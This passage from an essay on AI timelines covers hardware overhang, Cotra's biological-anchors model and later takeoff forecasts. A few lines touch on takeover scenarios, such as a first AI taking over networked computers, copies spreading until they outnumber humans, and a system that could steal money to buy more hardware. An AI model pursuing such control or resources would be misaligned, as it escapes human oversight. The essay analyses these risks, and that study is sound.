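Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, warned of this in a statement that *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes. He expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires, with an internet of other computers to take over. An overhang of three orders of magnitude takes about 17 years to build at 49% annual growth and about 25 years at the slower rate.

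Low estimates of the brain's computing power make an overhang more worrying, because they mean the surplus has been growing for longer. *Early retirement*, an undated Foresight Institute post, offers a guess of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for human-level thought. At graphics-chip prices from about 2008, that much computing cost $25,000 to $250,000, far less than AI Impacts' budget of $2.6 million. The post also predicts that hardware will change to suit AI algorithms once those are known, which would make each copy even cheaper.

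#### Why a late breakthrough would be sudden

Shulman and Sandberg used the overhang to argue that the later human-level AI comes, the more abruptly it will change the world. Their argument is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then build even better ones.

According to Sandberg's summary, software could be late because some research has to happen in sequence. A scientist can't design the next experiment before seeing the result of the last one, and some ideas depend on earlier ideas. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people would do in ten. More researchers and faster computers would then do little to speed up progress, and computers could pass the brain's level long before anyone finished the software.

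If software is easy, the first human-level system will appear as soon as a large project can afford the hardware. That project will already be using about as much computation as it can pay for, so it can't run many more copies straight away. The AI population, and the research it does, can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is hard, the project that finally succeeds can run many copies, or faster and larger versions, almost immediately. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will come late and change things gradually.

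Sandberg considered the late, sudden case more dangerous. Years of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared. Once the breakthrough came, developers would have little time to make the systems safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to skip precautions. He suggested preparing institutions in advance, and perhaps even slowing the improvement of hardware, though he doubted anyone would want to. He also considered speeding up brain emulation, which might produce human-level AI while hardware was still scarce. But neuroscience could be the bottleneck there, and emulations would then face their own hardware overhang.

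Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call the same possibility "computing overhang". In their scenario, copies of the first human-level AI spread across existing hardware until they outnumber humans, and some might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. However, running more copies leaves less hardware for speeding up each one. Speed is also harder to increase than the number of copies, because adding chips helps only up to a point when each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

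Today's hardware is far from enough for a population that large, unless software is much more efficient than the brain. Matching eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take about 80,000 times as many chips as OpenAI used to run its models in October 2025, or 800 times as many if a brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s.

### Whether gradual progress uses up the surplus

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes hardware part of a more general account of how fast AI could improve. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the book's basic equation:

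rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought hardware's recalcitrance could be low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. He also expected optimisation power to increase once a system reached human level and attracted investors. He therefore expected that AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it in minutes to years, rather than decades.

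A participant in the discussion under the guide objected that developers would already have used this easy source of improvement. If hardware is cheap and more of it can partly make up for weak software, a project trying to reach human level should buy a lot of it along the way. It would be surprising if the project got there with a small machine and only then thought of buying a larger one. The participant made the same point about reading, arguing that a system that can learn quickly from the whole internet at human level would probably have read most of it while learning to read.

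One reply was that AI might not improve gradually. The right algorithm could be so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until it is complete, and extra hardware would have been useless before then. But anyone who argues this has to explain why progress would jump, and the overhang doesn't explain it. Another reply was that a human-level system could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That option matters more for a small group with little money than for a government project that already has as much hardware as it can use.

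AI development since 2023 supports the objection. Developers have spent heavily on hardware for systems that are still below human level in important ways, and the cost of running the best models has risen. Developers are using the hardware surplus to make up for weaknesses in the software, much as the objector predicted. If the next model reaches human level this way, the first copies will be expensive and relatively few.

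The surplus can come back within a year or two, though. If AI prices keep falling as fast as they have, a system that costs as much as a human when it first appears could cost a tenth as much within about a year and a half, so the same budget would run ten times as many copies. That growth would be slower than Tallinn or Bostrom feared, but much faster than that of any human workforce.

### How much hardware is free in 2026

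For much of 2026, AI companies had little hardware to spare. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes OpenAI's decision to end its video service Sora and frequent outages at Anthropic as demand for agents grew. The Information called the competition for GPUs the most intense since 2022. Early in the year, SemiAnalysis found that customers renting chips without a contract wouldn't give them up, even after prices rose.

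Chips became easier to get towards the end of the year. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some start-ups had rented too many servers. Parekh noted that Anthropic was handing back chips. Neither report measures the surplus, but chip rents had fallen only modestly, so the surplus was probably a small share of all the hardware in use.

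A hardware overhang can exist even when all chips are in use. AI Impacts defines it by how much hardware people could divert to a new system, which includes chips busy with less valuable work. A company with human-level software could outbid almost everyone who now uses those chips, though rising rental prices and other customers' long contracts would slow it down.

One company could gain only a limited amount of hardware in this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, and that all the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Even if OpenAI took over every other AI chip in the world, it would have only 7 to 10 times as much hardware as before. That is at most one order of magnitude, whereas several orders of magnitude more hardware were supposed to be available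 after a late breakthrough.

A larger increase would have to come from software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all AI research and development, better software alone could plausibly keep accelerating progress, even with a fixed amount of hardware. In the combined condition, s would keep rising while P stayed fixed. If s rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run a hundred times as many copies. The kind of overhang Shulman and Sandberg described is a stock of hardware that developers can use up once. Software improvement could create a new surplus each time, so a sudden increase in AI would still be possible even if every chip were busy.

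## Forecasts built on training compute

Most hardware-based forecasts since 2020 are based on when a developer will be able to afford to train a human-level system, rather than on when hardware matches the brain per dollar. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. She expected a human-level system to run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which ten H100s supply for $27 an hour at October 2026 rental prices. Most of her median estimates for training it lie between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. At the same prices, even 10³¹ FLOP would cost $7.6 trillion.

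This forecast's own inputs imply that hardware has already matched the brain per dollar, so such a match doesn't refute the forecast. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's, and at Grace's prices that much computing cost only $100 an hour in 2015.

Transformative AI (TAI) would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), Cotra's model estimates the year in which a developer could obtain enough computation to train a single AI model that would have this effect if many copies of it were running. The estimate does not directly account for data, regulation or other possible delays.

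### From the brain to a training run

Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. For the estimates she trusted most, she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × D.

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second (three or four words, when reading). H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and D is the number of examples.

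Cotra multiplied the brain estimate by ten to get an F of 10¹⁶ FLOP, because she judged the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. Dividing by about 30, a typical ratio of computation to parameters, gives a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more examples, and Cotra assumed that D grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples for a network of this size.

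She was least certain about H, which she called the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word. A model that has to learn new professions might get useful feedback only after months or years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons. With a short horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

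10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of about 10³¹.

She added three estimates that rest on other biological comparisons, or "anchors". The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows up. The genome anchor keeps F but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, with training examples that last years. The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor:

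10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
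| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Cotra doubted the genome anchor because a simple prediction based on it had failed. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the genome determined how much compute training takes, a mouse-sized network that could learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build networks that learn this quickly.

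Cotra's evolution figure is rough, but a more accurate one would hardly change the forecast. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt converted the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP, using the efficiency of the human body. Their upper limit is 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. At the growth rates she assumed, that difference shifts the forecast by less than two years.

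### A lifetime of brain computation

The lifetime anchor gives the lowest requirement. Cotra allowed 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

An H100 also performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so this would take one chip 32 years, or a thousand chips 12 days. At $2.74 per chip-hour, it would cost about $760,000. Chips in real training runs reach perhaps half their peak speed, which raises the cost to about $1.5 million.

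Developers passed one human lifetime of computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP, years ago. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2019, or a tenth of a lifetime. According to Epoch AI, Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, or two and a half lifetimes. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and probably more than 10²⁶, or a hundred lifetimes, for GPT-4.5. None of these systems was transformative, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

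Cotra expected this and thought a machine would need about a thousand times the unadjusted lifetime figure, partly because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. Babies may also be born with knowledge that a machine has to learn, such as what a face looks like.

The thousandfold increase brings the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then argued from efficient markets that if as much computation as AlphaStar used, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have trained it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

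*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* defends the anchor by arguing that the brain may use a fundamentally different learning algorithm from a deep neural network. If so, trends in how much data neural networks need would not predict how much a brain-like system would need. Companies would also still lack the algorithm, which would explain why they have not built such a system but would make software the bottleneck.

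### What a lower brain estimate changes

If we learn that hardware matched the brain per dollar long ago, the effect on this model depends on why. If hardware was cheaper than people thought, only the model's hardware price has to change, but if the brain does less computation than people thought, most of the training requirements fall as well.

Lowering the estimate of the brain's computation reduces some anchors more than others. The lifetime and genome anchors are proportional to the estimate, so a hundredfold reduction in it makes them a hundred times lower. The neural-network anchors fall further, because a smaller network also needs fewer training examples. If the number of examples is proportional to network size raised to the power 0.8, the compute requirement is proportional to the brain estimate raised to the power 1.8, and the same reduction makes it about 4,000 times lower. The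 evolution anchor doesn't change, because it starts from the nematode and doesn't use the human estimate.

| Anchor | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before the efficient-markets correction | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |
| Short horizon | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10³¹ | 4 × 10³⁴ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Medium horizon | 8 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁸ |
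| Long horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁸ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |

The evolution anchor partly depends on the brain estimate. Cotra assigns 10,000 FLOP/s to a nematode with 7,500 synapses, or slightly more than one FLOP/s per synapse. A forecaster who lowers the human figure because each synapse needs less computation should lower the nematode's too, but need not if the reason is that large brains use many neurons for the same job.

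Lower compute requirements don't always mean that transformative AI is closer. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the lifetime anchor falls to 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have already exceeded that without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against the anchor, so forecasters should shift its probability to the higher anchors. A low brain estimate therefore shortens timelines less than the table suggests.

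### From the requirement to a date

The rest of the model estimates how soon developers can meet the requirement. AlphaStar's final training run cost about $1 million for 10²³ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra assumed that this figure would double every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years.

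A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions produce a date. By 2025, price-performance has doubled twice and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms have also become about four times as efficient, so this does the work of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. Forecasters call that quantity effective compute. From then on it doubles 1.3 times a year:

1/2 (spending) + 1/2.5 (prices) + 1/2.5 (algorithms) = 1.3.

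That is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 24 doublings away. At that rate, the doublings take about 19 years, which gives a date of 2044.

Cotra's full model gives a median of 2052, partly because spending in the model reaches its limit in the early 2040s. Epoch AI reports the model's probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050, then moved it to 2040 in 2022.

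The growth assumptions matter as much as the anchors. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the predictions of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, into Cotra's model. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. With the training requirements unchanged, the model's median date moved to about 2090. But the superforecasters underestimated spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and a more expensive one had already taken place when Hadshar wrote.

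### How the forecast turned out

Cotra's model left out AI's own contribution to AI research. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson added it in a model described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He estimated that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do a fifth of them, weighted by their economic value. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, that increase would take ten years. But systems that can do a fifth of the work attract investment and help to design better chips and algorithms. According to the abstract published by his funder, Coefficient Giving, the model's median estimate for the time between the two systems is three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

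The feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks even 2043 now looks late. He credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and with forecasting spending and hardware prices fairly accurately. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model to explain why the date still seems wrong.

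According to Alexander, effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, compared with a forecast of 1.3. The forecast for algorithms was therefore too low by a factor of 2.3, which explains about three-quarters of the threefold gap on a logarithmic scale.

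The table applies both growth rates to Cotra's anchors. This simplified recalculation treats each median as exact and ignores all limits on growth. The middle column uses Cotra's assumptions from 2025, and the last column starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Date with Cotra's assumptions | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2030 |
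| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2053 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

At the faster growth rate, the dates for the anchors from short horizon to evolution fall within ten years of one another, although the training compute they require differs by a factor of ten billion. The choice of brain estimate also matters less, since an estimate a hundred times lower brings the dates for the neural-network anchors forward by only three and a half years, compared with nine at Cotra's rates.

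The later dates in the last column are the least reliable, because spending can't keep growing at this rate. Crox expected growth to slow, since by about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

#### Why algorithmic progress was so hard to forecast

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers. They found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy. She also used a summary of Grace's 2013 study of six fields of computing. Both sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks. Cotra thought progress towards a general system would be slower, so she lengthened the halving time.

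| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, six fields | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Cotra, from 2025 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Superforecasters in 2022, image classifiers | 1.6 years | 1.5 times |
| Epoch AI in 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's review | 8 months | 3 times |

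If Cotra had used the image-classifier rate unchanged, the error would have been about a third smaller on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

The figure of 3 is also uncertain. Some critics think Epoch AI overestimates the rate because its method confuses running existing models more efficiently with getting better performance from new, larger ones. To allow for this, Crox used 1.5 times a year in his most conservative scenario. Epoch AI's rate is for training, whereas the similar figure from Gundlach and colleagues is for running finished models. Cheaper training allows a system to be built sooner, after which cheaper running lets a company operate more copies of it.

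The blogger Nostalgebraist had already argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, mainly the continued fall in hardware prices, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that the model used single values for such rates instead of ranges, which would have given early dates a higher probability.

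#### Crox changed more than the growth rates

Alexander attributes the corrected date of 2030 to the new growth rates, but Crox made a second change that mattered about as much. Crox started from a version of Davidson's model that gave a date of 2040 for full automation of the economy. The new growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034.

Crox then replaced Davidson's training requirement, which was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP on the same scale and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He combined this with Davidson's estimate of how much more computation each further share of tasks requires, and got 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure. With both changes, the central scenario reached full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative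 one in 2035. The average was 2030.

The 2.5% is a judgement that Crox found hard to ground in data, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His requirement no longer needs an estimate of the human brain's computing speed, because it starts from what existing AI systems can do. It still depends indirectly on brains, because Davidson based his estimate of the remaining computation partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

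### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane and by 1920 many people could, but a curve of engine power would not have shown what they learned in between. He also thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. For both reasons, he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

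One answer is that the method was meant to set limits on the date, not to predict it exactly. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful for this purpose. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date. A new approach could get there sooner without contradicting that limit. This argument defends the model's later dates well, but it only weakly defends the 8% probability for 2030, which forecasters could easily read as a reason not to prepare.

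Astral Codex Ten argues instead that by early 2026, AI had improved through larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. On this account, Yudkowsky was right about the date, but existing methods succeeded early and the new paradigm he expected had not appeared. Alexander adds that the strange anchors barely affected the estimate, because the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result.

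A critic of Alexander's essay replied that this defends the number but not the reasoning behind it. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, from a range with the return of Christ at one end and a gift of alien technology at the other. No one would trust the economist again just because the extremes cancel. The critic sees the nematodes as a similar reason for distrust, because the computation done by worms has no bearing on how humans evolved. Multiplying rough guesses fails when one of them is irrelevant to the question, though it works when each is off by a factor of two, since five such errors typically combine to less than a factor of five.

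This is a fair criticism of the evolution anchor, but Cotra gave that anchor only 10% of the weight. It is less convincing against the neural-network anchors, which combine the brain estimate with measured trends in how real networks learn. Nobody can yet check whether the compute requirements from those anchors are right. The known error is in the growth rate, and a better theory of the brain would not have prevented it.

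#### Horizons and reasoning

Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and have not become transformative. This confuses two meanings of horizon. Cotra's H is the length of a training example, while the tests Alexander cites measure the length of task a finished system can complete. Cotra wrote that a model trained mostly to predict the next word might transfer what it learned to much longer tasks. Language models that can do tasks that take people hours after such training are therefore some evidence for short horizons, though developers now also train them on longer tasks.

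The critic's best example of a new approach is reasoning at length. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting a trained model write much more text before it answers. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change real but too small to explain Cotra's error. One reader of the critic's reply agreed, estimating that reasoning gave about two years of progress at almost no cost and then quickly came to cost more than hiring people.

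Reasoning at length matters for the crossing because it moves part of the computation from training to running, and Cotra's model has no term for that. If the first human-level systems must reason for a long time over each step, the cost of running them could delay their use even after someone has trained one. A forecaster would then need to estimate running costs as well.

### What a past crossing changes in each type of forecast

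If hardware already matches the brain per dollar, that most affects forecasts that treat the compute needed to run AI as scarce, such as those of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. It removes all or most of the obstacle that these forecasters expected to determine when advanced AI would arrive.

In Cotra's forecast, training compute is the limiting factor. Learning that hardware matched the brain per dollar in 2015 or 2020 would not change her forecast, because her inputs already imply it. New evidence that the brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s would move her date earlier, and evidence that it needs 10¹⁷ would move it later. Hardware price trends matter only because they affect how soon a developer can afford the training.

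Crox's 2025 forecast also treats training compute, and the algorithms that make better use of it, as scarce. Changing the date of the crossing has almost no effect on the forecast, whatever the reason for the change, because Crox starts from the systems of 2024 and uses brains only to help judge how much those systems still have to improve. His result depends mainly on how much research those systems could do and how much more computation the remaining improvement will take.

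The economic model *GATE* treats both running and training compute as scarce. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of work, and the hardware available for running AI determines how much of that work it does. *GATE*'s figure for the hardest tasks is 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Renting that much compute at October 2026 prices costs $87 an hour if the hardware runs at full speed, slightly less than the human costs. A lower brain estimate would therefore make each AI worker cheaper and speed up growth once AI can do the work, but it would not directly bring forward the training run that makes the work possible.

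The scenario *AI 2027* instead describes a shortage of the computation that researchers need to test new ideas. In it, a company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at 50 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than before because there aren't enough chips for experiments. Cheap human-level hardware would let the company run more copies, but they would all share the same chips for their experiments.
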